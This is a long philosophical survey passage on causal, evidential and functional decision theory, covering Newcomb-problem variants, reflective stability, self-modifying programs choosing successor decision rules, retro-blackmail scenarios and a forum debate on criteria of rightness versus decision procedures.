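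Some recent writers try to make instability less of a problem. Suppose a reliable predictor puts $100 in whichever of two boxes he expects the agent not to take, or $50 in each if he expects her to take neither. She can take one box or a guaranteed $40. By CDT's calculation, at least one box is always worth $50 or more, but if she takes a box, she will nearly always find it empty. Jack Spencer and Ian Wells have used choices like this to argue that CDT recommends gambling when it is rational to play safe. Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, replies that CDT does so only for risk-neutral agents. A causal decision theorist can adopt a risk-averse version of CDT and take the $40, or hold that risk aversion is irrational and reject the intuition that the agent should play safe. This reply doesn't escape Gallow's proof, which is about risk-neutral agents.

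Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, defends CDT by asking how anyone could build the predictor. He finds that instability can arise in "Newcomb insurance", a variant of Newcomb's problem with a sequence of decisions, but only if the predictor simulates the agent's thoughts, which is beyond present technology. Even then, he argues, reasonable ways of resolving the instability lead to a sensible decision.

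### When the best act beforehand is the one to regret

Avoiding regret can conflict with doing what was best in advance even where CDT is stable. In the original Newcomb problem, one-boxing is the best policy in advance, yet Irene can be certain before she one-boxes that two-boxing would have paid her $1,000 more. A two-boxer never has this regret, but she usually gets only $1,000.

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) contains a sharper version of the conflict. Researchers who study learning often judge an agent by her regret, meaning the difference between what she earned and what some other way of choosing would have earned from the same offers. In one variant of Newcomb's problem, an agent who one-boxes with probability p expects a reward of

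1/4 + p/2 + p(1 − p)/4

This rises from 1/4 if she never one-boxes to 3/4 if she always does. But the policy that minimises her regret is the one with the lowest reward, because one-boxing raises the value of the option she turns down by more than it raises her own reward.

Arntzenius would not accept that the one-boxer's greater wealth counts in her favour. But his own principle, Desire Reflection, is a problem for the CDT agent who hears about the game before the prediction. On Gallow's account of how she views her future choices, she hopes beforehand that she will one-box but knows that she will prefer to take both boxes when the time comes. She can foresee this change in her desires, so she violates the full form of the principle. She satisfies the weak form only because the change doesn't depend on her learning anything. She stops wanting the device that would make her one-box once the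 predictor has acted.

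## What a causal decision theorist would turn itself into, 2009 to 2015

The device that a CDT agent wants before the prediction, and refuses afterwards, settles only one choice in one game. A computer program that can edit its own code could replace its whole way of choosing with any method that anybody can write down. Skyrms had asked whether a theory recommends itself. If it doesn't, we can also ask which method it recommends instead.

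Soares and Fallenstein took up this question in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2014) to answer an objection to their work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to make advanced AI safe. According to the objection, programmers would hardly need to worry about decision theory if an intelligent machine could find and repair the faults in its way of deciding. A flawed starting method would do no lasting harm, provided that it led the machine to choose a good successor.

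A decision method is reflectively stable if an agent who uses it, given the chance to replace it, would choose only a method of the same kind. This is stricter than Meacham's self-recommendation, which requires only that a theory rank itself among the best. For example, an agent who accepts any plan that is good enough might keep this rule or switch to always taking the best plan, since both could be good enough. Her rule recommends itself but is not reflectively stable. CDT fails both tests if the agent expects to face Newcomb's problem and the prediction has not yet been made.

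### Before and after the copy

Soares and Fallenstein start with a Prisoner's Dilemma that two players play once. If both cooperate, each gets 2, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets nothing. A program that follows CDT will play against an exact copy of itself. The two programs will make the same move, but neither move affects the other. Events happen in this order:

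1. The program may rewrite itself.
2. Somebody copies it.
3. Each copy may rewrite itself.
4. The copies play.

At step 1, the program's rewriting affects the other player's move, because the copy will contain whatever the program writes. If it leaves itself alone, both copies will defect and it will get 1. If it makes itself cooperate, it will get 2, so CDT recommends the change. If the program misses this chance, then at step 3 it gives some probability p to the other copy's cooperating, and nothing it does can change p. Making itself cooperate has an expected value of 2p, and leaving itself alone has an expected value of 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1, so neither copy changes anything and each gets 1.

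The opponent does not have to be an exact copy. Soares and Fallenstein suggest that a machine could face a dilemma like this with its own programmers, who know its workings well. If they studied it and then matched its move 90% of the time, a policy of cooperating would bring it 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 on average, and a policy of defecting 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2. Under CDT, it should rewrite itself to cooperate if the programmers haven't studied it yet, and defect if they have.

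The program has the same preferences and uses the same formula at steps 1 and 3, but by step 3 it also holds the other copy fixed. Soares and Fallenstein use the term "optimization target" for an agent's preferences combined with its way of working out what would happen if it acted differently. A CDT agent's target changes over time, and at step 1 the agent has reason to prevent that change.

The drift can be expensive for someone who can't rewrite herself. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, an online explainer that favours FDT and its relatives, describes a CDT agent who expects Newcomb's problem and pays an assistant $100 to threaten to shoot her if she takes both boxes. Later she unexpectedly gets the chance to pay another $100 to send the assistant away, and she does. The predictor foresaw this and left the opaque box empty, so she goes home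 with $800. If she had rewritten herself instead, she would not later have wanted to undo her commitment.

### Two predictors

Suppose a CDT agent gains the power at 7 a.m. to rewrite how she makes decisions, and she will play Newcomb's game twice later that morning, each time with a different predictor. The early predictor examined her at 6 a.m., and the late predictor will examine her at 8 a.m. Each is right 99% of the time about what she will do with its boxes. The early predictor accounts for the rewriting by forecasting it, and the late predictor does so by looking at the result.

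The late prediction is an effect of what she does at 7 a.m. Making herself one-box in the late game is therefore worth $990,000, and making herself two-box is worth $11,000. The early prediction belongs to K, the part of the world she holds fixed. If p is her probability that the early predictor filled the box, one-boxing in that game is worth p × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more. Adding the two games together gives the value of each possible successor:

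| Early predictor's boxes | Late predictor's boxes | Value at 7 a.m. |
|---|---|---|
| Take one | Take one | p × $1,000,000 + $990,000 |
| Take one | Take both | p × $1,000,000 + $11,000 |
| Take both | Take one | p × $1,000,000 + $991,000 |
| Take both | Take both | p × $1,000,000 + $12,000 |

The third row is best for every value of p, so she turns herself into an agent who takes both boxes from the early predictor and one box from the late one.

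She can work out that p is probably about 1%, since the early predictor will have followed the same reasoning. She then expects $1,001,000 from the whole morning. An agent who took one box in both games would average $1,980,000, and a CDT agent who never rewrote herself would average $22,000. The higher average doesn't change her mind, because she thinks it is already settled whether the early predictor's million is in the box.

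People who work on these problems call her successor Son-of-CDT. It differs from both CDT, whose followers play as in the fourth row, and FDT, whose followers play as in the first. She doesn't prefer an FDT successor, even though FDT agents collect from both predictors, because by her calculation at 7 a.m., installing FDT can't put anything in the early box and would lose her the $1,000 beside it.

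Her verdict does depend on which successors she can choose from. If she had to choose between remaining a CDT agent and becoming an FDT agent, she would choose FDT, which is worth $978,000 more to her. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) make this kind of dependence explicit in *Understanding Trust*. They define an agent as trusting a later self if she would not prefer to modify it, and they say that any such claim must state which modifications are possible.

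### What the successor is like

According to Arbital, the successor generally follows logical decision theory, the family that includes FDT, for correlations formed after 7 a.m., and CDT for correlations formed earlier. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, she will cooperate with a clone made of her after 7 a.m. She will defect against a clone made at 6 a.m., even though that clone rewrote itself in the same way when it had the chance.

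The clock time matters only because it usually shows which predictions depend on the rewriting. According to Arbital's *Son of CDT*, the successor still two-boxes if the predictor examined the original CDT agent and used that to predict what successor she would write. A prediction made at noon from a 6 a.m. brain scan therefore counts as made before the rewriting.

To write the successor's rule as a formula, we can take the formula for CDT and put a policy π in place of the act. If T is the time of the rewriting, the value of a policy is

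U_T(π) = Σ_K P_T(K) · Σₒ P_T(o | π installed at T, K) · U(o)

The K's now describe whatever is outside her influence *at T*, and P_T is her probability function at T. The successor finds a policy with the highest value and does whatever that policy assigns to her situation. She doesn't need a list of the problems ahead, because she can apply the formula to each one as it comes up. In Burgess's terms, she keeps every commitment that would have been worth making for games that were still in their first stage at T.

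This is close to the causal version of Meacham's cohesive theory, with T as the date of the initial beliefs. Because the successor ranks policies, she also does well when both boxes are transparent. If the predictor examined her after T, she leaves the $1,000 behind even when she can see the $1 million in the other box.

Son-of-CDT's successors will keep the same 7 a.m. cutoff. Suppose that at 10 a.m. she could replace herself with a CDT agent, which would take both boxes from the predictor who examined her at 8 a.m. By the values fixed at 7 a.m., a policy of replacing herself this way would cost her $979,000, since the predictor would very probably foresee it, so she declines. In cases like this one, Son-of-CDT is reflectively stable even though CDT, which selected it, is not.

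A CDT agent would choose a different successor if she expected a different kind of predictor. Arbital describes a character who puts a million dollars in the box only for people who decide by taking the first option in alphabetical order. If she expected to meet that character often enough after 7 a.m., she would rewrite herself to choose alphabetically. Demski and colleagues conclude that any proof that agents will keep their decision method has to assume a "fair" world, because otherwise agents could face penalties just for keeping it. The predictors in Newcomb's problem are fair in this sense, since they respond only to what people do.

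### Retro-blackmail

If every predictor is early, a CDT agent has no reason to rewrite herself. A prediction based on her DNA, for example, is early no matter when she gains the power to change herself, because her DNA was already set. This case is far-fetched for a human being, but a program's source code exists before anybody runs it, and somebody may have kept a copy.

Soares and Fallenstein build their main example on this, starting with ordinary blackmail. A program has become rich by trading shares. A researcher can perfectly predict what any program will do if he has its source code. He gets this program's code and writes a virus that would crash the market, which would cost him and the program at least $150 million each. Once he releases the virus, the program has a day to stop it by paying him $100 million. He hates risk and will release the virus only if he is quite sure that the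 program will pay.

If the program follows CDT, it will pay, because losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. The researcher can foresee this, so he releases the virus. He would not release it if he could see that the program would refuse to pay. A CDT program that can rewrite itself *before* he obtains its code can easily avoid the threat by making itself refuse, since this changes what he will find.

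In the version they call retro-blackmail, the researcher already has the program's original source code. The program may rewrite itself after he acquires the code but before he decides whether to release the virus. Both of them know this, and he takes it into account in his forecast. But he bases the forecast on the original code, which the program can no longer change. If q is the probability that he expects payment, the program's prospects are as follows:

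| | He expects refusal and does nothing | He expects payment and releases the virus | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit to refusing | $0 | −$150 million | −q × $150 million |
| Don't commit, and pay if necessary | $0 | −$100 million | −q × $100 million |

By a causal calculation, q is the same in both rows, so committing can only make things worse, and the program declines. The researcher predicts that it will decline, releases the virus and collects $100 million. If he had found a program that would commit, he would not have released the virus, and that program would have lost nothing.

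Soares and Fallenstein add that a CDT program might pay a significant sum to *avoid* the commitment. How much it would pay depends on q, the probability it assigns to the researcher having foreseen a program without the commitment. If q = 1, having the commitment installed would cost it $50 million, so it would pay $49 million to prevent that.

Letting the program rewrite itself before the researcher stole the code would not help either. The researcher reasons about the original code, so by a causal calculation, nothing the program has done since it first ran affects his forecast. Son-of-CDT therefore pays too, no matter when the program rewrites itself.

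Soares and Fallenstein contrast this with a program that reasons as an FDT agent does. It reasons that the researcher makes the forecast by simulating the same code the program is now running, so the simulated program will reach whatever conclusion the real one reaches. If the real program commits, the simulated one does too, and the researcher leaves the program alone.

Soares and Fallenstein identify two repairs. The first is to choose policies instead of acts. This is enough for ordinary blackmail, because refusing is the best policy, but not for retro-blackmail if the program still evaluates each policy by its causal effects. The second is to treat identical computations as having identical results wherever they occur. Son-of-CDT includes the first repair from T onwards but doesn't include the second for anything before T. They admit that nobody had a fully satisfactory account of how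 to make the second repair.

### What an EDT agent would change

Soares and Fallenstein briefly say that EDT has a similar instability for similar reasons. Another of their examples, evidential blackmail, shows how it can arise. A program that invests in shares assigns a 0.4% chance to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher finds out whether the scandal is real and predicts perfectly whether the program would pay him if he asked. He sends it a message demanding $100 million in exactly two cases: there is no scandal and it would pay, or there is a scandal and it would refuse. He explains all this in the message but doesn't reveal which case is true.

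When an EDT program receives the message, it calculates that if it pays, there is no scandal and it loses $100 million, and that if it refuses, there is a scandal and it loses $150 million. So it pays, although paying has no effect on whether there is a scandal. A CDT program refuses.

Before the message arrives, the EDT program would see things differently. The chance of a scandal is then 0.4% whichever policy it follows. These are the expected losses:

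- **Pay on receiving the message:** 0.996 × $100 million + 0.004 × $150 million = $100.2 million.
- **Refuse on receiving the message:** 0.004 × $150 million = $0.6 million.

Under EDT, the agent should therefore rewrite itself to refuse, and it would pay up to $99.6 million for the chance to do so. After reading the message, it would no longer choose to rewrite itself, because becoming a program that refuses would be evidence of a scandal.

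As with the transparent boxes, an EDT program would still change itself at points when a CDT program no longer would. In retro-blackmail, an EDT program that hasn't yet seen the virus would commit to refusing, because committing is strong evidence that the researcher has made a favorable forecast. It would also one-box against both the early and the late predictor.

### What a critic of CDT can conclude

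If its followers may choose from all methods, CDT does not tell them to become FDT agents. Some one-boxers might have hoped that it would, because causal decision theorists would then have to concede defeat by their own standard. A critic can still complain that CDT endorses something other than itself, and that even the method it endorses does badly in some cases.

*Understanding Trust* supports the first complaint. Demski and colleagues call a theory that recommends switching to a different theory "in some sense inconsistent", giving CDT in Newcomb's problem as their example. The inconsistency is between what the agent wants her later self to do and what that later self will want to do. CDT doesn't contradict itself, because rewriting oneself and taking boxes are different acts.

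Arbital puts the complaint in terms of simplicity. A causal decision theorist has to study both rational choice and the complicated method that a rational agent would force on her future self. A logical decision theorist has only one subject to study, because on this view rational agents would want to keep choosing as they do now. Arbital concedes that simplicity and self-approval are not enough to make a theory correct. Alphabetical Decision Theory, the rule of taking the alphabetically first option, is very simple, and an agent who followed it would choose it over Causal Decision Theory and Logical Decision Theory.

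A causal decision theorist can reply that Son-of-CDT is exactly what causal reasoning should produce. At 7 a.m. the agent gains a new power, and using it affects what predictors find from then on. The date in the successor's rule matters for the same reason as the date of a vaccination, which protects people from later infections but not from those they already have. A successor without a date in its rule would give up $1,000 in the early game, and the agent could expect no benefit from this by her own standards.

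The reply could also draw on Schwarz's description of a bound agent as an automaton. Son-of-CDT would then be a tool that a rational agent builds, not a rival to CDT as an account of rational choice. This is more convincing for a device that makes someone take a particular box than for a program that works out what to do in situations nobody foresaw. Such a program seems to make decisions, and we can ask whether they are rational.

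Retro-blackmail is less damaging to CDT than it first appears, because it has the same structure as Newcomb's problem. Committing to refuse corresponds to taking one box, and the researcher's forecast to the contents of the opaque box. People who accept two-boxing will say that the program was going to face the virus whether or not it committed, so it was right to keep the option of paying. The example also requires the researcher to rely entirely on the old code. If the program could show him its new code before he decided, committing would affect his decision, so CDT would recommend committing.

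But the example does rule out one defence of CDT, that the theory's bad results would disappear as soon as its followers could change themselves. *Causal decision theory is unsatisfactory*, a blog post about the same research programme, suggests this defence by saying that any sufficiently powerful intelligence built to use CDT would soon modify itself to stop using it. Retro-blackmail shows that some bad results would remain after the change. Meacham had already made this point with a prediction from before the agent's birth, but his case gave nobody a reason to look for such agents, whereas a blackmailer has a $100 million incentive to look for programs that started out with CDT.

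Soares and Fallenstein conclude that programmers can't leave the choice of decision theory to the machine. Causal decision theorists can accept this without giving up their theory. A programmer who hasn't yet written the code is in a better position than the program will be, because what she writes will causally affect what a blackmailer later finds in the code. According to CDT, she should therefore write a program that would refuse to pay, even in retro-blackmail, and such a program would not follow CDT.

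## The charge that a correct theory would endorse its own use, 2017 to 2019

Soares and Fallenstein drew a lesson for programmers from the fact that CDT recommends replacing itself, and in 2017 Yudkowsky and Soares turned the same fact into an objection to CDT. Their argument takes up one paragraph of a long paper:

1. The correct decision theory would endorse its own use.
2. According to CDT, an agent who has the opportunity should change herself so that she stops using CDT in future dilemmas.
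3. CDT is therefore a poor candidate for the correct theory.

Both sides accept this account of what CDT advises, as long as the agent can still influence some of the predictions she will face. They disagree about whether a correct theory must endorse its own use. Yudkowsky and Soares say only that we would expect it to, and they conclude only that CDT is not a strong candidate. They also prefer to reserve "rational" for decision procedures that our best theory endorses. This usage doesn't count against CDT, because if CDT were our best theory, the rational procedure would be whichever one CDT recommends adopting, and CDT could still be right about which acts are rational.

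### How functional decision theory works

Yudkowsky and Soares offer FDT as a replacement. It treats a decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function that maps an agent's beliefs and goals to an act. Two working calculators given 6288 + 1048 will both show 7336 because they compute the same sum, even though neither affects the other. Similarly, an accurate predictor has a model of the agent that computes the same function she does. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the prediction and the act both "subjunctively depend" on that function. When an FDT agent considers taking both boxes, she imagines the function giving that answer in the predictor's model too, so she imagines an empty box.

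CDT and FDT have very similar formulas. Let V be the value of the outcome and x what the agent has observed. She should choose the act a that gives the highest value of

CDT: E[V | do(Act = a), x]

FDT: E[V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)]

E is an expectation, P is her probability function and G is a map of what depends on what. do(…) means that she sets one variable directly in her model and changes only the things that depend on it. A CDT agent sets her physical act and treats x as a fact, whereas an FDT agent sets the output of her function for the input x and doesn't otherwise hold x fixed. The FDT agent leaves the $1,000 behind even when she can see the million, because if her function's output were to take both boxes on seeing a full one, she would probably be looking at an empty one. In the smoking lesion problem she smokes, as a CDT agent does, because a lesion doesn't compute anybody's decision.

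A function's output for a particular input is a matter of logic, so an FDT agent has to ask what would follow if a logical truth were false. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about conjectures that may turn out to be contradictory. But Yudkowsky and Soares have no method for working out the map G, and they call this perhaps the largest open problem for FDT. The formula can't settle whether a human predictor with a page of notes computes the same function as the person she is studying, because the answer has to be in G already.

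Critics may also suspect that FDT agents think they can control the past. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that CDT has a similar puzzle if the world is deterministic, because the agent chooses by imagining several acts when she can perform only one.

### Three reasons to act as if bound

Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that leaving $1,000 beside a visible million looks odd, and compare it to paying the driver who rescued Parfit's hitchhiker. In their version, the driver detects lies with 99% accuracy, the payment is $1,000, and being left in the desert is as bad as losing $1,000,000. The driver rescues only people she expects to pay, just as the predictor fills the box only for people it expects to leave the $1,000. Yet many people would pay the driver but take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that people answer differently because of how the two stories are told, perhaps because the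 hitchhiker's has moral overtones, and they put little faith in intuitions that change so easily.

However, the moral overtones could be a real difference between the hitchhiker and the player. A commenter on Schwarz's post on binding suggests that the case for FDT may depend on simplistic assumptions about utility, since people also care about integrity and doing the right thing. A hitchhiker who values keeping her word loses something by not paying, whereas the player has not given anyone her word.

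Yudkowsky and Soares offer three arguments for leaving the $1,000, based on precommitment, the value of information and utility. They present the point about self-endorsement as another way of putting the argument from precommitment. Any CDT or EDT agent who knew that the game was coming would bind herself to leave the $1,000. They argue that if it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it should also be rational to behave predictably as though one were bound. Binding takes foresight and can cost money, and an FDT agent gets the same result without either.

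In their everyday example, getting fit is worth $1,000,000 to someone and takes a few dozen visits to the gym, while skipping a visit is worth $1,000. A CDT agent skips today's visit because going today is neither necessary nor sufficient for going on other days. An FDT agent expects to make the same decision next week as she does today, so she goes.

Gauthier had made the same inference, that if a disposition is valuable, acting on it is rational. Parfit's man with the drug is a counterexample to inferences of this form. Yudkowsky and Soares say that for practical purposes the action is what matters. This is true for the predictor, who responds only to what the agent will take, but a theory of rational choice has to tell the agent what she has reason to take. Unlike a bound agent, an unbound one still needs a reason when she reaches the boxes.

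The argument from the value of information starts from a common principle in economics that a fully rational agent should never expect new information to make her worse off. An EDT agent does expect this, since she would pay for a blindfold. An FDT agent has no use for one because she would leave the $1,000 anyway. Whatever its force against EDT, the argument doesn't count against CDT, because a CDT agent would take both boxes with or without the blindfold and so wouldn't pay for it either.

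The common view that information is harmless also has exceptions under every decision theory. If burglars spared people who didn't know the combinations of their own safes, anyone would be better off not knowing. Information is reliably harmless only when nobody else reacts to what the agent knows or to what she would do if she knew it. In the transparent game, the predictor reacts to what she would do with the information.

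The argument from utility is that leaving the $1,000 works, because a predictor who understands the three theories will nearly always fill the box for FDT agents and leave it empty for the others. Yudkowsky and Soares add that supporters of any theory would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter follows FDT. They think it would be strange if parents had to hide decision theory textbooks to keep their children from believing the correct theory. They say that the argument from utility gives the other two arguments "their teeth". If people did get more of what they wanted by binding or blindfolding themselves, Yudkowsky and Soares would plausibly endorse those practices.

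A causal decision theorist can share the parent's hope. Before the prediction, she would be delighted to learn that her daughter is a one-boxer, but after it she would advise her daughter to take both boxes. She can hope that her daughter has a disposition without advising her to act on it, just as Rachel could envy Irene's disposition without admiring her choice.

Yudkowsky and Soares also respond to the old reply that the predictor rewards irrationality. They accept that it can explain why a bad theory, such as the alphabetical rule, sometimes does well. But they argue that using it against a new theory that does well in other problems too assumes the point at issue. They know of no "fair" problem in which FDT does systematically worse than a rival. Informally, a problem is fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on what she does in that problem.

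Schwarz questions this standard with Newcomb's Revenge, where the million goes to people who would take both boxes in the original game. He doesn't see why his demon is any less fair than the usual predictor, since each rewards people for having a certain disposition. The definition separates the two cases, because the outcome of Newcomb's Revenge depends on what the agent would do in a game she isn't playing. But it has trouble with a game that Yudkowsky and Soares describe in a footnote, in which someone keeps a copy of a particular FDT agent and punishes anybody who acts as the copy does. The FDT agent always loses and a CDT agent might win, although the punishment depends only on what people do. Yudkowsky and Soares consider the game unfair to the FDT agent but admit that they can't yet turn this judgement into a general rule.

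Their best evidence against CDT is a case with no prize for one-boxing. The man in Damascus knows that Death predicts perfectly and will be waiting in whichever city he chooses. Suppose he values survival at $1,000,000 and the journey to Aleppo costs him $1,000. If he deliberates until he reaches equilibrium, as Joyce recommends, he will be 50.05% sure of staying, and by CDT's calculation each city will be worth $500,500 to him. Somebody then offers him, for $1, a coin that even Death can't predict, which would give him a 50% chance of living. By CDT's calculation a toss of the coin is also worth $500,500, because he already treats Death's location as independent of his own, so he declines to pay the $1 and dies.

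A causal decision theorist can hardly blame this result on a predictor that rewards irrationality. The man turns down a real chance of survival even though he knows he will otherwise die. The example would count against CDT even if nobody could modify themselves, because it concerns an act that CDT recommends now.

The self-endorsement argument is therefore less important than it first seems. Anyone who judges decision theories by how well their followers do on average already has a reason to reject CDT. For those who reject that standard, a theory that sometimes recommends changing how they decide is no more troubling than one that recommends changing jobs.

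### Binding as one more act

Yudkowsky and Soares report that Burgess and Joyce both accept that CDT is inconsistent over time and consider this rational. Joyce said so in a conversation with them in 2015.

Defenders of CDT can reply that when it recommends self-modification, it is working as a causal theory should. A theory of rational choice ranks the acts available to an agent at a given time, and switching on a binding device is one of those acts. CDT recommends the device and rejects one-boxing by the same formula, because only the device can affect the prediction. If CDT didn't recommend the device, it would be ignoring a very large effect of switching it on.

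CDT doesn't contradict itself about the later choice either. At seven o'clock, a CDT agent can want herself to take one box at nine and still judge that taking both will be rational then. She wants the same thing at both times, as does the father in Parfit's robbery. He wants to save his children both before and after he takes the drug, and it is still rational for him to make himself behave irrationally.

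Schwarz holds that a bound agent no longer decides anything. If so, even the appearance of a conflict goes away, because CDT recommends that some agents arrange to have no decision to make, and never recommends *deciding* to take one box.

He also describes how people might get from this position to FDT. When he taught Newcomb's problem to undergraduates, he noticed that few one-boxers relied on EDT. After some discussion, many agreed that their reasoning would also lead them to leave the $1,000 when both boxes were transparent, which EDT forbids. They thought that committing to one-boxing would make the million likely, which is correct for someone who hears about the game before the prediction.

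To extend the idea to everybody else, we could say people should bind themselves now, in case they ever meet such a predictor. We could then say they should bind themselves to choose as successful agents do in any kind of problem. Finally, we could drop the binding and say people should deliberately choose an act because agents who are disposed to choose it do well. Schwarz thinks this leads to a family of theories that includes FDT, Meacham's cohesive theory and Justin Fisher's "disposition-based decision theory". Dropping the binding is questionable because it turns a reason to stop deciding into a reason to decide in a particular way.

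### A criterion of rightness and a decision procedure

In November 2019 Shlegeris took questions on the Effective Altruism Forum in *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*. A reader worried that academic philosophers seemed sceptical of decision theories like FDT. Shlegeris replied that he had read critics such as Schwarz and wasn't persuaded.

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, suggested that the two sides were mostly asking different questions. He distinguished a criterion of rightness, which is a standard for which decisions are rational, from a decision procedure, which is a process for making decisions. CDT's criterion is that a decision is rational only if it would cause the largest expected increase in value, and its procedure is to always make decisions that meet that criterion. Garfinkel was sympathetic to the criterion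 but didn't think that anyone should build AI systems to follow the procedure. He knew a few other people who favoured CDT, and as far as he knew none of them recommended building such systems either.

He then set out what a critic would have to show:

1. Over their lifetimes, agents who follow the CDT procedure get less expected utility than agents who follow certain other procedures.
2. Agents should follow whichever procedure will give them the most expected utility over their lifetimes.
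3. So agents should not follow the CDT procedure.
4. If agents should not follow a procedure, the matching criterion is false.
5. So the CDT criterion is false.

Yudkowsky and Soares started from the expectation that if a theory's procedure is bad, its criterion is false. Without that expectation, someone can consistently believe that CDT is true and that nobody should follow it. Garfinkel granted that CDT's failure to recommend its own procedure is some evidence against the criterion. But he observed that utilitarians often say that people shouldn't go about calculating utilities, and few philosophers consider this a decisive objection to utilitarianism. He saw no reason to be stricter with decision theories. Parfit had treated the self-interest theory the same way.

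Garfinkel countered this evidence with a principle he called "Don't Make Things Worse", which holds that a decision that would definitely make things worse is not rational. FDT agents break this rule in one of Yudkowsky and Soares's own examples. A blackmailer demands $1,000 and threatens to publish something that would cost the agent $1,000,000. He sends the letter only if he expects her to pay, but 0.09% of the time he wrongly expects payment from someone who would refuse. A policy of refusing costs $900 on average, compared with $1,000 for a policy of paying. So an FDT agent refuses even after receiving the letter, though she knows that he has misjudged her and that refusing will cost her $1,000,000.

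Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, answered that a general policy of following Garfinkel's principle makes things worse, and that CDT agents themselves would rather be people who didn't always follow it. Garfinkel replied that this objection relies on a second principle, that one should never commit to a policy that will sometimes make things worse. He found his own principle about decisions compelling, but this one about policies hardly compelling at all.

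He called the two principles inconsistent, and they do clash if the predictor is perfect and at least one option has to be rational. Before the prediction, the agent will definitely end up poorer if she doesn't commit to one-boxing, so the rule about decisions forbids not committing. If she does commit, she will later leave behind $1,000 that she could have had, so the rule about policies forbids committing.

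Garfinkel tested his intuitions on a version of a case by the philosopher William MacAskill. A predictor who errs once in a trillion times puts a million dollars in a transparent box if it expects you to open the box, and a bomb if it expects you not to. You walk in and see the bomb. Opening the box will kill you painfully, but you can leave and go home to your family. Garfinkel thought it deeply irrational to open the box. He saw nothing odd in also thinking that it could be rational, before the prediction, to take a pill that would turn you into someone who opens it. The pill almost guarantees the million, and the risk of death is worth taking unless you value your life at more than about 10¹⁸ dollars.

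Bensinger quoted a reply by Abram Demski to MacAskill's original case, in which the predictor's error rate is one in a trillion trillion. Demski compared someone who complains about the bomb to a gambler who complains about losing a bet at trillion-trillion-to-one odds. He thought we should include how agents come to be in a decision problem when we describe it, and judge agents by how they do across all the ways it could go. This clearly states the ex ante standard but gives the person looking at the bomb no reason to adopt it, since she isn't being offered the bet and can walk out.

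A participant writing as ESRogs questioned whether our intuitions draw distinctions as fine as those between Garfinkel's principles. It also sounds right that a *rational person* wouldn't take a decision that would definitely make things worse, or that taking it would be bad policy. If people at first find all these versions about equally plausible, the intuition doesn't fully support CDT, because the procedure CDT recommends would sometimes make things worse. Garfinkel answered that his own intuition clearly favoured the version about decisions. The bomb case suggests that he isn't unusual, since it is much easier to imagine taking the pill than opening the box.

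Bensinger said that the difference between criteria and procedures was one of the main grounds for complaint against CDT, not something its critics had overlooked. He argued that a person who follows CDT can't satisfy it by adding a few rules of thumb. She has to give up CDT altogether, even as her way of choosing which rule to follow, and she needs the power to modify herself before she can do well by CDT's own standard. Other theories do not require this power, and Bensinger counted this requirement against CDT even if CDT is only a criterion. He also thought that people who praise CDT make it harder for themselves to do what it recommends, because they will find it difficult to abandon a theory they identify with.

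Needing a power that hardly anybody has is a drawback in a theory, and it would be a good reason to prefer a rival whose advice was otherwise as plausible. But a theory that avoids this drawback by requiring people to open the box with the bomb has a drawback too.

Bensinger also objected to Son-of-CDT, the procedure that CDT would select. Suppose a voter adopts it on her twentieth birthday, and her friends think about elections much as she does. Bensinger argued that she would cooperate with them if they had come to think alike the summer after her birthday, but not if they had done so the summer before, and he saw no principled reason for the difference. Garfinkel doubted that the resemblance would lead her to cooperate in either case. Changing her procedure doesn't cause her friends to vote, so by a causal standard she gains nothing by responding to the resemblance. Garfinkel seems to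 be right unless her change influences her friends, in which case the date matters for an ordinary causal reason.

Bensinger eventually called self-consistency a secondary issue. His main objection was that CDT gets people less utility, whether or not they can modify themselves. Garfinkel replied that this claim is ambiguous. If we judge adopting a procedure by its causal effects, no procedure can beat the one CDT selects, because CDT selects the one with the best effects. If we judge it by what adopting it is evidence for, or by what depends on adopting it in FDT's sense, another procedure may do better, but then we have already assumed a rival to CDT.

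Bensinger wanted to avoid the problem by counting the utility that agents actually get on average. Garfinkel objected that a foolish gambler who gets lucky hasn't chosen rationally. Averaging over enough players would remove the luck, but it would also compare people whose boxes were full with people whose boxes were empty, and two-boxers have never accepted that comparison.

### Decisions that begin before the boxes

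Some philosophers try to reconcile binding oneself with choosing. Wolfgang Spohn argued in "Reversing 30 years of discussion" (2012) that causal decision theorists should take one box. Viger, Hoefer and Viger explain in *The philosopher's paradox* (2019) that on Spohn's account the player has already decided by the time the predictor studies her. Her decision then causes both the prediction and what she later does at the boxes, so she has a causal reason to decide on one box. Spohn conceded that it sounds strange to say someone has been decided all along "without ever having reflected on the matter", and thought this might be the one weak part of his account. Schwarz cites him as also recommending that we bind ourselves to one-boxing before we have any reason to expect the game.

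Viger and colleagues try to repair the weak part by treating a decision as a process that takes time, like a golf swing. Instructors insist on a good follow-through, although the ball has left the club before the follow-through begins. Suppose a golfer with an injured shoulder reasons that stopping after impact can't affect the ball and will spare her some pain. She will hit one bad shot after another, because a swing she intends to cut short is already worse when the club meets the ball. Likewise, a player who intends to take both boxes at the end reveals that intention at the start, when the predictor interviews her.

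If this is right, a CDT agent has no reason to want a binding device, because the choice at the boxes is the last stage of a decision that began before the prediction and helped to cause it. Viger and colleagues add that if the player falls ill and a friend who hasn't been interviewed takes her place, the friend should take both boxes, since nothing in the friend's mind influenced the predictor.

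The golfer's case shows why she should plan to follow through, but not that following through is useful once the ball is in the air. If a bystander caught her arm just after impact, the ball would land in the same place. Viger and colleagues admit that the player's final choice doesn't cause the million to be in the box and that by then she can no longer influence the predictor. They answer that whatever she does will follow from a process that left telltale signs. A causal decision theorist can agree and still ask why the player should give up $1,000 to reveal that the signs were good.

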